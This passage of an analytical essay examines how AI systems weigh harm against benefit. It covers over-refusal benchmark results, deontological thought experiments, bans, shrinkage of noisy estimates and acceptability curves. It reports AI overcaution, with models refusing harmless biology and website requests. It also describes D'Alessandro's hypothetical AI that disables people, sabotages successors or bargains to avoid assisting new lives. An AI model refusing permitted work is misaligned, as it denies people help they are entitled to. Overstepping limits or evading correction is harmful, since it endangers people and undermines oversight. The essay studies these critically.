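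They are also weak evidence of the weight a model places on harm, because the refusal may not come from the model. A provider can run a separate classifier that blocks a request before the model answers, and another filter that blocks the answer afterwards. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests that look harmful, Opus 5's classifier blocked 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from a separate system with its own threshold.

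Refusal rates are much higher in some fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models 12 harmless biology research prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The 95% interval for Opus is 81.9% to 96.4%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the calculation assumes 60 independent answers, and there were only 12 different prompts.

Sonnet's rate is within the 50% limit, so a very large weight on harm could produce it from noise alone. Opus's rate is too high for that if each prompt truly has zero harm and the model makes one unbiased reading of it. Even if the error were fixed for each prompt, so that the model always refused it or never did, 11 or more of the 12 prompts would be refused only about 0.3% of the time. Something else must contribute. The model may add up many imagined harms, its estimates may be too high on average,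 a classifier may cause some refusals, or its developer may think that these prompts carry some real risk.

A fixed weight on harm is also hard to reconcile with how much a request's framing affects refusals. *RefusalBench* found that Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all prompts, harmless and otherwise, under the standard framing and 86.7% under one of the alternatives. DeepSeek R1 went from 0% to 31.1%. If these models compare benefits with harms, the new framing must have changed their estimates or the weight they place on harm.

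Comparing models is a better test. If models had equally good estimates and differed only in how heavily they weighted harm, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no such pattern, with a correlation of −0.03. Refusals of harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, while several models kept harmful compliance near zero. This suggests that models differ considerably in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With only 21 models, though, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off could still exist.

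The refused requests often dealt with persuasion, politics or other sensitive subjects. Llama-3-8B, a small, older model, declined to build a website because it would feature debatable content. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* attributes such cases to surface signals of risk. If so, the estimate of harm is wrong, and lowering the weight on harm would reduce these refusals but also let through more harmful requests.

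### When having children looks impermissible

A heavy weight on harm can also forbid ordinary acts even when the estimates are perfect, since most things people do cause some harm. Moral philosophers have worked on this problem longer than AI developers have, because deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by duties as well as results, usually treats harming as worse than failing to benefit. Many deontologists now hold a moderate version, which puts a large but finite weight on harm. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) asks what a capable AI would do if its developers gave it that view.

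One danger is that it would object to people having children. The argument runs in five steps:

1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a life to the person who lives it are not dramatically greater than the harms.
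5. So having children is wrong.

The third and fourth steps depend on the weight. A life with four units of pleasure for every unit of pain passes at w = 3 and fails at w = 5. The philosopher David Benatar reached the same conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro points out that a strong asymmetry makes that claim unnecessary, because a mostly good life can still fail.

An AI that accepted the conclusion might decline to help. Deontologists generally think that each agent should avoid doing wrong, and that this does not permit harming other people to stop them from doing wrong. But some deontologists also defend the principle that an agent may commit a smaller violation now to prevent itself from committing larger ones later, and D'Alessandro sees the threat there. Suppose the AI expects people to use it to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds.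 If it counts helping to create each new life as a separate wrong, then disabling about 10¹⁰ living people to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more looks like the smaller violation.

This would happen only if the AI held that particular principle, saw its future versions as itself, and had the power to act. Even then, it might choose something less drastic, such as sabotaging its successors or bargaining with people. D'Alessandro's more general worry is easier to accept. Most people who found that their moral theory favoured extinction would take that as evidence against the theory, but we can't count on an AI to do the same.

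### The paralysis argument

The argument about children needs a heavy weight on harm, but MacAskill and Mogensen reach a broader conclusion with almost any weight above 1. In their example, shaking a box of enchanted dice earns you $1, but the result will also either save a stranger's life or kill a stranger, and you have no reason to think one more likely than the other. Ordinary expected value favours shaking the box, because the chances of saving and killing cancel out and leave the $1 gain. If killing counts for more than saving, you should not shake it.

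They argue that driving to the supermarket is much like shaking the box. The car slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who will go on to delay others. Over the years, some of these new people will cause fatal accidents, and others will replace people who would have caused them. You can expect the trip to lead to many deaths and prevent many others, without any idea who will die or be saved.

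Let b be the foreseeable benefit of the trip and D the expected size of its distant benefits. You have no reason to expect more harm than benefit, so the expected distant harm is also D. The margin is

b + D − wD = b − (w − 1)D,

and the break-even weight is 1 + b/D. If the distant effects are as large as the foreseeable ones, you can drive at any weight below 2. If they are a thousand times as large, any weight above 1.001 forbids it. The weight has to exceed 1 for the argument to start, but the size of the uncertain distant effects does the rest.

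Staying at home would also change the future, so the argument depends on a second asymmetry, between doing harm and allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen assume that if you sit still, you merely allow whatever follows, and that harms you allow do not carry the extra weight. They also have to rule out a matching bonus for actively doing good, since that could cancel the penalty for harm. To argue against the bonus, they give the example of a vial of medicine that you can use to save one person or leave for someone else who will use it to save five. You should clearly leave it, so benefits you bring about yourself do not seem to count for more than benefits you allow.

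They regard the result as absurd and use it to challenge the two asymmetries, not to argue that anyone should do nothing. They think the most promising way out is to try to benefit the distant future directly, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction, so that the expected distant benefit is far larger than the expected distant harm. If the act had no other benefit, then at w = 3 the expected distant benefit would have to be more than three times the expected distant harm. This permits very little except work on behalf of future generations, which is a far more demanding morality than most deontologists want.

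Some philosophers have tried to stop the argument earlier by claiming that such remote effects are not really the driver's doing. Charlotte Unruh rejects this idea in her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020). A person has a strong reason not to tip an unknown chemical into a well if they know only that it will turn poisonous one day, even though they can't say who will drink the water or when. Similarly, the driver knows that there will be victims but can't name them.

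In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), she proposes her own answer, that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when, judged beforehand, the act raises nobody's risk of harm. Tipping the chemical raises the risk for everyone who might use the well. Driving to the supermarket is as likely to prevent harm to any given person as to cause it, so the extra weight on doing harm does not apply. D'Alessandro thinks this answer is correct.

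MacAskill and Mogensen had argued against a similar reply with the example of an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more people on board. The ambulance makes everyone in town safer, yet most people think the town should not buy it. Whether the example counts against Unruh depends on which risk matters. If each person's overall risk of harm matters, the ambulance lowers that risk, and her principle seems to remove the special objection to buying it. If the risk of harm through this particular act matters, the ambulance raises that risk, but so does the trip to the supermarket, which takes it from zero to something positive. Unruh's defender has to accept the ambulance or find another difference between the two cases.

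The overall-risk version would change the order of the calculation. The usual rule counts the harm in every possible outcome and applies the weight to the total. The overall-risk version first works out how an act changes each person's expected welfare, with gains and losses cancelling, and then applies the weight only to people who come out worse. The distant effects of a shopping trip then come to zero. But an AI that estimated the change separately for millions of people would bring back the one-sided error from the list of imagined harms. To avoid this, it would need to treat effects it knows nothing about as exactly zero, or estimate them for large groups together.

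### Absolute prohibitions

To avoid the problems of a constant weight, a designer might forbid certain acts outright and weigh everything else normally. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a reason for this that does not depend on any moral theory. Suppose a system concludes that it should kill a million people. Perhaps its developers would want this if they knew all the facts, or perhaps its goals are wrong. As invented figures, say the developers give the first explanation a one-in-a-million chance and the second a one-in-a-hundred chance. The second is then 10,000 times as likely, so a ban on such acts will almost always correct an error. Barrington also hopes a ban would help keep systems from resisting shutdown and from trying disastrous acts while they learn.

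In the rule's terms, a ban gives some harms infinite weight, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of them. D'Alessandro observes that virtually every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a system with a zero-risk ban could do almost nothing.

A common repair is to forbid an act only when the probability of serious harm passes a threshold. D'Alessandro objects that this gives no guidance when every option is forbidden, even if one option would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen raise a different problem. In their example, pressing a button brings you a modest benefit but has a chance, just under the threshold, of killing one person. If you then learn that it would kill a million people instead, with the same probability, the rule still permits you to press it.

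Barrington's version avoids both problems by limiting the expected violation instead of the probability of a violation. The system rounds each option's expected violation to the nearest multiple of a chosen unit, then picks the option with the smallest result, breaking ties by highest expected value. With a unit of 0.02 expected deaths, anything below 0.01 rounds to zero. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person is then permissible if the benefits are worth it, but the same chance of killing a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, so it is not permissible.

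Noisy estimates matter near the cut-off of 0.01 expected deaths. If an act has 0.009 expected deaths, the rule permits it, but a system whose estimate has a standard error of 0.003 will estimate more than 0.01 about 37% of the time and refuse. Under a constant weight, wrong decisions near the boundary matter little. This boundary takes no account of benefit, however, so the system might refuse an act that would have saved thousands of lives. A probability threshold has the same weakness.

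A more accurate estimate can also reverse an AI system's decision, even when everyone could predict the reversal in advance. Barrington describes a man aiming a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at a woman named Amber. If the loaded chamber comes up, firing kills her but holding back lets many other people die. If an empty one comes up, firing only frightens her. Suppose a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero. He should then fire, because many lives might depend on it. But if he learned whether the next chamber was loaded, he should hold back either way, since firing would either kill her for certain or frighten her for nothing. Barrington accepts this as a consequence of treating killing as forbidden and small risks of killing as allowed.

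Small risks can also add up. A million answers that each carry 0.001 expected deaths would all round to zero, although together they should lead to about 1,000 deaths. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as an agent takes more risks, so that it cannot take a series of risks one at a time that the limit would rule out together. That requires a running total of past risk, and if small estimates cannot fall below zero, the total will include false harm, just as any other long list of such estimates would.

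### A weight that grows with the harm

A designer can avoid a sharp cut-off by using a curve that penalises large harms more than proportionally. For example, a system can score a benefit of b as ln(1 + b) and a harm of h as −(eʰ − 1), then add the scores. Small benefits and harms count about equally, but each extra unit of benefit counts for less and each extra unit of harm for more. If the system applies the curve to several goals, it gives priority to the one with the worst result without ignoring the others. This is a soft form of maximin, the rule of making the worst result as good as possible.

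| Benefit | Harm that cancels it | Equivalent constant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 58 |

When an AI system imagines many small harms, it wrongly refuses less often with the curve than with a constant weight. For the harmless act with a benefit of 5 and 25 imagined harms, scored separately, the system refuses about 74% of the time with the curve and about 96% of the time with a constant weight of 4.9. That constant weight gives the same verdict as the curve when there is only one harm.

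A single harm estimate that is a few units too high, however, works almost like a prohibition, even though the formula contains no threshold. Under the curve, it takes a benefit of about 594 to outweigh a harm of 2, and about 190 million to outweigh a harm of 3. At a constant weight of 4.9, those figures would be roughly 10 and 15.

The verdict also comes to depend on the unit of measurement. On the curve, the medicines question's benefit of 10 and harm of 2 score 2.4 and −6.4, so the assistant should refuse. If the designer had chosen a unit ten times as large, the benefit would be 1 and the harm 0.2, scoring 0.69 and −0.22, and the assistant should answer. With a constant weight, changing the unit for both quantities would not change the verdict. A designer who adopts the curve therefore has to choose its scale, and needs estimates that are accurate in absolute size as well as in their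 ratio.

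## Whether to correct the estimates or change the weight

Very large weights, curves and bans all leave the harm estimate as noisy as it was. A designer could instead correct the estimate and leave the weight unchanged. Which remedy is better depends partly on whether noise alone is a reason to give harm more weight.

### Why noise alone leaves the weight unchanged

Suppose a system has worked out how probable each possible value of B and H is, given all its evidence. The expected values that follow from those probabilities are called posterior means. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so

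expected margin = posterior mean of B − w × posterior mean of H.

If the estimate of harm is a posterior mean, doubt about the harm is no reason to raise w. Suppose one act certainly does 2 units of harm and another is equally likely to do 0 or 4. A designer who wants the highest expected margin should reach the same verdict on both, whatever w is, because both have the same expected harm.

The bus traveller who took the route with the shorter average time followed the same reasoning. Vickers and colleagues apply it to any forced decision in a 2023 article, also called *Decision curve analysis*. Health economists use it too. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* applies it to choosing between treatments because someone has to pick one and can't put off the choice.

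A raw estimate usually differs from the posterior mean because it ignores what people knew beforehand. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, considers an innovation that costs $10,000. Before any study, its benefit has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of $100,000. If a study then estimates the benefit with a standard error of $10,000, the innovation is worth adopting when the estimate exceeds $10,100. With a standard error of $100,000, the estimate has to exceed $20,000. The cost is the same in both cases, but the noisier study is weaker evidence that the benefit is far from zero.

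### Shrinking each estimate towards the average

Gelman's calculation is an instance of shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards the value expected beforehand, called the prior mean. For an estimate with reliability r, the corrected value is

r × estimate + (1 − r) × prior mean.

The correction leaves an estimate with a reliability of 1 unchanged and replaces one with a reliability of 0 with the prior mean. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) discusses the same formula for exam results, where it is known as Kelley's formula. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected value is the posterior mean.

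Take a system with w = 5 that handles requests with an average benefit of 5 and an average harm of 2. Its benefit estimates have a reliability of 0.8 and its harm estimates have a reliability of 0.4. The corrected benefit is 0.8 × estimated benefit + 1, and the corrected harm is 0.4 × estimated harm + 1.2. Putting these into the usual rule and dividing by 0.8 gives

act if estimated benefit − 2.5 × estimated harm > 6.25.

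The designer still values harm at 5 times benefit, but the coefficient on the raw harm estimate has halved, and there is now a fixed threshold of 6.25. The threshold is needed because the average request isn't worth answering at this weight (5 − 5 × 2 = −5), so the estimates have to provide enough evidence that a particular request is.

| Raw benefit and harm | Raw margin | Corrected benefit and harm | Corrected margin |
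|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 1 | 3 (act) | 7.4 and 1.6 | −0.6 (refrain) |
| 20 and 4.5 | −2.5 (refrain) | 17 and 3 | 2 (act) |

Correcting the harm estimates makes the system more cautious about the first request, where the estimate is low partly because of luck, and less cautious about the second, where it is probably too high. With the raw estimates, no single weight would make the system refuse the first request and answer the second, as it does after correction, because refusing the first requires a weight of at least 8 and answering the second requires one below 4.4.

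If the harm estimates become noisier while everything else stays the same, their coefficient falls and the bar rises.

| Reliability of harm estimates | Coefficient on raw harm | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 11.25 |

In the last row, the system ignores the harm estimate but still accounts for harm, because the bar includes five times the average harm.

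A designer who can't correct the estimates may still gain by changing the weight on them. Whether to raise or lower the weight depends on the requests. Suppose true benefits and true harms are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 4 and 1 respectively. The next table shows the average true margin per request, counting a refusal as zero, for the original group and another with an average benefit of 15.

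| Average benefit | Raw estimates, w = 5 | Raw estimates, best single weight | Corrected estimates, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.16 (weight of 8) | 0.36 |
| 15 | 5.09 | 5.35 (weight of 3.5) | 5.36 |

In the first group, the typical request isn't worth answering, so a larger weight partly makes up for the doubt the system should have about its estimates but lacks. A smaller weight is better in the second group, where the typical request is worth answering. The harm estimates are equally noisy in both groups, so the designer can't tell from the noise whether to raise or lower the weight.

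### Selection indices in plant and animal breeding

Breeders have long kept the value of a trait separate from the coefficient on its measurement. Smith (1936) wanted to select the plant lines with the best genes, but larger, non-heritable differences masked the heritable ones. He looked for the combination of visible characters that best indicated a line's genetic value. *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes* (Hazel, 1943) extended the method to choosing parents by the expected merit of their offspring, according to *Restricted Selection Indices* (Kempthorne and Nordskog, 1959). Hazel built three of these indices from records of a pig herd in Iowa. He defined a trait's economic weight as the extra profit expected from one unit of improvement in it, which does not depend on how accurately the trait is measured.

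Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, give Smith's solution as

β = P⁻¹Cw.

Here w is the list of economic weights, C contains the variances and covariances of the true traits, P contains those of the measurements, and β is the list of coefficients to use on the measurements. For unrelated traits with unrelated errors, each coefficient is the economic weight times the reliability. In the example above, this gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for benefit and 0.4 × (−5) = −2 for harm, and the ratio of their sizes is the 2.5 in the corrected rule. The full prediction also has a constant, which breeders can drop because it changes every animal's score equally. A system that may refuse every option has to keep the constant, because it produces the bar of 6.25.

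Correcting benefit and harm separately wastes information if acts that do more good also tend to do more harm. *Index weights or Economic Values for a dairy index* (van der Werf, 2014) gives an example from dairy breeding. An extra unit of milk protein is worth $6, an extra unit of feed costs $4, and a cow eats half a unit more feed for each extra unit of protein she produces. If nobody measures feed, the weight on protein should fall to 6 − 0.5 × 4 = $4. Alternatively, the breeder can predict each cow's feed from her protein and keep the original weights of 6 and −4. Both methods rank the cows identically.

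Van der Werf also compares the two approaches for a well-measured trait and a poorly measured one whose true values have a correlation of 0.5. Each unit of the first adds 1 to the total value and each unit of the second subtracts w, like benefit and harm. Correcting the traits separately and then using the economic weights achieves 99.2% of the possible gain at w = 1 but only 82.5% at w = 2. At w = 2, the best coefficients on the separately corrected estimates are 0.21 for the first trait and −1.59 for the second, a ratio of about 7.6 instead of 2. A high benefit estimate is then partly evidence of harm that the harm estimate has missed.

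In this real case, poor measurement makes the relative coefficient on harm larger. Estimating benefit and harm jointly would produce the same effect with w still at 2, which makes the weighting easier to explain. Van der Werf recommends publishing the economic values instead of the index coefficients, because the coefficients vary from bull to bull with the amount of data and are hard to interpret. A developer who records only the final coefficient on harm will have the same trouble explaining it.

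### How much a wrong weight costs

Breeders also have to estimate the economic weights, and prices change before the improved animals reach farms. Vandepitte and Hazel (1977), in *The effect of errors in the economic weights*, measured how much wrong weights reduce the efficiency of selection in an index for pigs. Making any one weight 50% too high or too low reduced it by less than 1%. Random errors in all the weights at once reduced it by less than 2.6% when their standard deviation was up to half the true weight, and by about 15% when it was equal to the true weight. Underestimating a weight generally caused a larger loss than overestimating it, though this depended on the size of the errors. Reversing the sign of the weight on feed efficiency reduced the efficiency of selection by 76%.

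The predicted gain was much more sensitive to errors in the weight than the selection itself was. Setting the weight on feed efficiency 50% too low made the prediction about 23% too low, and setting it 50% too high made the prediction about 28% too high. Brascamp reports in *Sensitivity of overall economic gain and correlated responses* that wrong weights in the Dutch national pig scheme barely changed the overall economic gain but considerably changed how much each trait contributed to it. If the same holds for AI systems, two weights could produce similar total scores with quite different amounts of harm.

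Vandepitte and Hazel warn against generalising from their results on pigs, and the warning matters for a system that decides whether to act. Choosing the best animals requires only a good ranking, but such a system also needs the right threshold for acting, which a wrong w shifts. In the example with corrected estimates and a true w of 5, using 7.5 would make rankings 2% less efficient, and using 2.5 would make them 5% less efficient. When the system must instead answer or refuse each request, using 7.5 loses 39% of the achievable gain, and using 2.5 is worse than refusing everything, with an average margin of −0.68 per request.

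### Where shrinkage goes wrong

Shrinkage moves an estimate towards a group's average, and a request belongs to many groups with different averages. Wainer (2000) describes two people with the same test score from groups with different means, so Kelley's formula gives them different corrected scores. Similarly, suppose a request has an estimated harm of 3 with a reliability of 0.4. If it counts as an ordinary health question, with an average harm of 2, the corrected harm is 2.4. If it counts as a question about dangerous drug combinations, with an average harm of 6, the corrected harm is 4.8. With a corrected benefit of 20 and w = 5, the margin is 8 in the first case and −4 in the second.

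Brennan also objects that corrected scores are biased for individual acts. An act that truly does 8 units of harm, in a group that averages 2, will get an average corrected score of 4.4 over repeated measurements. The correction is right on average across all the acts that receive the same estimate, which is what matters when choosing a policy for them. But a regulator who wants to know how often the system recognises its most harmful acts will still find that it understates their harm.

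The formula can fail badly even on average if the distribution of harm is far from normal. If 99% of acts do no harm, 1% do 50 units of harm, and the estimates have a standard error of 5, the reliability is about 0.5 and an estimate of 50 shrinks to about 25. But a harmless act would almost never receive an estimate of 50, so the true harm is almost certainly 50. Doubling the weight would restore the 50 units but also double the penalty on small false alarms, so the designer should instead replace the straight-line formula with the actual posterior mean.

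### When the estimate is a median

Before increasing w, a designer can ask whether they would still want the increase if they knew the exact harm. If not, the increase is a response to uncertainty about H, and putting it in w adds weight to harms that are estimated precisely as well as to uncertain ones.

Consider an estimate that is a median, so that the true harm is as likely to be above it as below. Let the possible true harms follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of harm is normal with standard deviation s. Very large harms then pull the average above the median:

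expected harm = median × exp(s²/2).

The factor is 1.65 at s = 1 and 7.4 at s = 2. If the 2 units of harm in the medicines example were a median, expected harm would be 3.3 at s = 1, and the break-even weight would fall from 5 to 3. At s = 2, the break-even weight would fall to about 0.7. A designer who uses medians should therefore penalise harm more than w alone would. But the factor belongs in H, because someone who knew the exact harm would not need it. Benefit needs the same correction if its estimate is also a median. When both estimates have the same s, the two factors cancel in the ratio of benefit to harm.

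Here s must measure the remaining uncertainty about true harm, not the noise in a raw measurement. Suppose harms have a median of 1, and both the true harms and the measurement errors have a log standard deviation of 1. A measurement of 4 should shrink to a median of 2, which implies an expected harm of 2.6. Multiplying the raw measurement by 1.65 would instead give 6.6. For a measurement of 0.25, the expected harm is 0.64, but multiplying by 1.65 gives 0.41. So applying the multiplier to raw measurements overweights harms that look large and underweights those that look small.

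### When the harm is irreversible

The health economists assumed that nobody could postpone the decision. If waiting would bring new information, an irreversible act has the added disadvantage of giving up the chance to use it.

For example, suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a dataset that it could never withdraw. The benefit is 10, the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and the weight on harm, w, is 4. Publishing now has an expected margin of 10 − 4 × 2 = 2. If the developer first ran a test that revealed the harm, it would publish only if the harm was 0, for a margin of 10. Testing first therefore has an expected margin of 5 before subtracting any loss from delay, so the developer should test first if that loss is less than 3.

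Raising w above 5 would also stop immediate publication. However, it would block a second dataset with the same benefit and a known harm of 2, even though there is nothing left to learn about it and its margin at w = 4 is still 2. Adding the test as a third option stops immediate publication of the first dataset without blocking the second. The argument for waiting also fails if only publication would reveal the harm. Refusing can be irreversible too, as when a patient needs an answer tonight.

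A permanent injury is worse than a temporary one, so it should have a larger H. If H already includes the lifelong loss, raising w because the injury is permanent counts that loss twice.

### When the probabilities themselves are unknown

Some people prefer a known risk to one whose probability they can't state, even when their best guess is the same for both. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, has more force when more data would not settle the probability, as with the share of patients a drug harms. Stronger assumptions could settle it, but Manski warns in *Personalized patient care under uncertainty* (2024) that they make the conclusion less credible.

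The request with two possible comparison groups is ambiguous in this sense, since its corrected harm could be 2.4 or 4.8. A designer who thinks the groups are equally suitable would use 3.6 and answer, with a margin of 20 − 18 = 2. An ambiguity-averse designer might use 4.8 and refuse. Better arithmetic can't remove this difference in attitude, so ambiguity aversion is a stronger reason for extra caution than noise is. The amount of caution still depends on how wide the range is. Using 4.8 instead of 3.6 is equivalent to raising the weight by a third for this request, but a request whose harm estimate is certain should get no increase.

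There are two ways to apply this caution inconsistently. One is to use the highest harm with an average benefit, although the benefit may be just as ambiguous. The other is to use the highest harm and also raise w because the harm is unknown. In this example, using the highest harm would raise the penalty from 18 to 24, and also raising w by a third would take it to 32.

### When many copies repeat one error

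A doctor who misjudges a drug harms only their own patients, but a widely used AI system can repeat the same misjudgement in every conversation. Suppose 10,000 answers each have an expected margin of benefit over harm of 2, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected total is 20,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 1,000, so an overall loss is practically impossible. If all the answers share one error, the standard deviation is 100,000 and the chance of an overall loss is 42%.

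The expected total is 20,000 either way, so a designer with a linear objective should keep the same weight. But many people would consider 10,000 injuries from one mistake worse than 10,000 unrelated injuries, perhaps because hospitals could not cope or the public would lose trust in every such system. They would still have this concern if they knew the exact harm. The best way to account for it is to calculate H for the whole deployment, including the extra damage from many injuries at once, because a larger weight on each answer would apply equally to independent errors.

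Correcting an error is also more valuable when many answers share it. With these figures, learning the true margin before deciding is worth about 3.1 units for a single answer. If all 10,000 answers have the same true margin, one study could reveal it for all of them and would be worth about 31,000 units. If the errors were independent, each answer would need its own study.

A designer who adds separate allowances for ambiguity and repetition may be counting the same doubt twice, because the part of an error that every copy of a system shares may also be the part that ordinary data can't resolve.

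Different teams can adjust for the same uncertainty more than once without noticing. Suppose a developer wants harm to count 3 times as much as benefit. The measurement team reports an upper estimate that is twice the expected harm. The modelling team takes it for a median and multiplies it by 1.65. A policy team then raises the weight, w, from 3 to 4.5 to allow for uncertainty in the harm estimates. The effective weight is now 2 × 1.65 × 4.5, or about 15. For a bet with equal stakes, the required chance of success rises from 75% to 94%, although each team adjusted only once.

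## Ways to choose a weight when the estimates are uncertain

When several teams each add an allowance for uncertainty, a developer who wanted a weight of 3 can end up with an effective weight of about 15. The damage depends on the choices the system faces. In some settings almost any sensible weight leads to the same decisions, so it is worth finding out how much damage a wrong weight would do before arguing over the right one.

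### How much a wrong weight costs

Psychologists were the first to argue that the exact weights hardly matter. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that scores with equal weights predict outcomes better than clinicians' intuition does. In one of its examples, retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), a score predicts whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. This score is B − wH with w = 1, and it classified 40 of 42 couples correctly.

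*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives a mathematical reason for using equal weights. Suppose several unrelated measurements, all on the same scale, predict an outcome, and their true coefficients are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing every coefficient with 0.5 loses, on average, 1/48 of the outcome's variance per measurement, or about 4% for two measurements. (Wainer's printed figure is half that because his integral leaves out the probability density.) Equal weights can predict new data better than fitted coefficients, which also fit the noise in their sample. The argument assumes that higher values of each measurement predict a higher outcome and that the measurements do not conflict with each other.

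McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, objected that real decisions nearly always involve conflict. If one option were both the most beneficial and the safest, we would choose it under any weight and wouldn't need a rule. Once we discard every option that another beats on both counts, choosing a more beneficial option from those left means accepting less safety.

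McClelland's formula shows how much this matters. Call the negative of harm "safety", let benefit and safety have equal spreads across the options, and let r be the correlation between them. The scores from weights w and v then have a correlation of

(1 + wv + (w + v)r) / √((1 + w² + 2wr)(1 + v² + 2vr)).

| Correlation between benefit and safety | Correlation between scores at w = 1 and w = 5 |
|---|---|
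| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.83 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 |
| −0.9 | 0.33 |

The lower rows are probably more relevant to an AI assistant, because a detailed answer to a risky question tends to be both more useful and more dangerous than a vague one.

Scores that correlate poorly with the true scores can still lead to a good choice, because the system only has to pick one option, not rank them all. McClelland considers a large set of options where benefit and safety, each between 0 and 1, trade off along a quarter circle. If the true weight is 3, equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in the true scores, yet the option they select has 90% of the best possible score. Any weight between 1.5 and 9 selects an option with at least 95%. A weight of 1/3, which reverses the order of importance, gives only 60%. Under a harsher trade-off, where each gain in benefit brings a nearly equal loss of safety,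 even small errors around a weight of 1 can lead to a much worse choice.

Dawes and McClelland both discuss a choice of ammunition by the Denver police. Experts had rated 80 bullets on the chance that a man shot in the torso could not return fire and the chance that he would die within two weeks. Under a linear rule, only three of the bullets could rank first, whatever the weights. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the most powerful bullet ranks first when the weight on injury relative to stopping power is below about 0.84, a compromise ranks first between 0.84 and 2, and the least injurious ranks first above 2. Someone unsure whether the weight should be 3 or 15 would therefore choose the same bullet either way. But someone who used equal weights when their true weight was 0.43 would get only 65% of the best available score.

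A rule that must answer or refuse each request is often more sensitive to errors in the weight than a ranking is. In the earlier example, using 7.5 instead of 5 barely affected rankings but lost 39% of the achievable gain. A developer can check how much the choice of weight matters for a particular system by estimating break-even weights for a sample of requests. Weights of 3 and 15, for example, give different verdicts only on requests with break-even weights between them. If those requests make up 3% of the total and the stakes are low, the developer can choose either weight.

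### Acceptability curves

When the weight does matter, a developer can calculate how the case for acting changes across all the weights someone might defend. Lynd and O'Brien (2004), in *Advances in risk-benefit evaluation using probabilistic simulation methods*, introduced a chart for this, the risk–benefit acceptability curve, and applied it to two drugs that prevent blood clots. They used a clinical trial to derive a joint probability distribution for benefit and harm, then drew 3,000 pairs of values from it for clots prevented and major bleeds caused. At each weight, the curve shows the share of pairs in which the benefit exceeds the weighted harm. Their charts express the weight w as 1/w, the number of bleeds a person would accept to prevent one clot, so accepting one bleed for every three clots prevented means w = 3.

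For the medicines question, suppose the estimated benefit is 10 and the estimated harm is 2, with standard errors of 3 and 1, and the assistant has no other information. The chance that answering is worthwhile is 95% at w = 2, 83% at w = 3, 50% at w = 5 and 17% at w = 10. The 50% point marks the break-even ratio, and a steeper curve means more certain estimates, as *Cost-effectiveness of medical interventions to prevent cardiovascular disease* explains for the equivalent curve in health economics.

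The curve shows how often an action is worthwhile but not by how much, so a high point on it is not always a reason to act. Suppose an action is sure to produce a benefit of 10, and has a 90% chance of causing a harm of 1 and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 21. At w = 5 it is worthwhile 90% of the time, but the expected harm is 3, so the expected margin is 10 − 5 × 3 = −5. With harms this skewed, the curve's 50% point also no longer marks the break-even ratio of the expected values.

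Requiring a high probability can also add hidden caution. If the developer lets the assistant answer only when the chance is at least 95%, the estimated margin has to exceed about 1.64 times its standard error. At w = 3 that threshold is 7 units, so the assistant would refuse the medicines question despite an expected margin of 4. The curve therefore doesn't settle two value judgements, the weight itself and how much worse it is to act wrongly than to refuse wrongly.

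The original method compares two options at a time. Lazo-Langner, Rodger and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing multiple competing interventions in the absence of randomized trials*, extended it to five anticoagulants and a placebo, using 55 studies of patients having hip or knee replacements. Plotting the curves together would show how likely each drug is to beat the placebo, but not which drug is best. So in each of 1,000 simulations, they recorded which option had the highest net benefit at each weight. Ximelagatran came out best overall and for knee replacements, but not for hip replacements. To suggest a starting point for the weight, they compared how often clots and bleeds kill, which only converts the two events into a common unit.

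These simulations can include a correlation between benefit and harm only if the analyst knows it, as noted in *PSM (Probabilistic Simulation Method)* from IMI PROTECT, a European project that tested methods for judging drugs. They also cover only the harms the analyst includes. Lazo-Langner and colleagues, for example, counted only major bleeding.

Drug regulators do not treat such analysis as routine. CIOMS's *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), written by experts from regulators, industry and universities, recommends additional quantitative work when the balance is marginal or very uncertain. It describes the decision as straightforward when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse. It also recommends showing the effects of uncertain evidence separately from those of uncertain preferences, which an acceptability curve does by putting each on its own axis.

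### Drawing weights and estimates together

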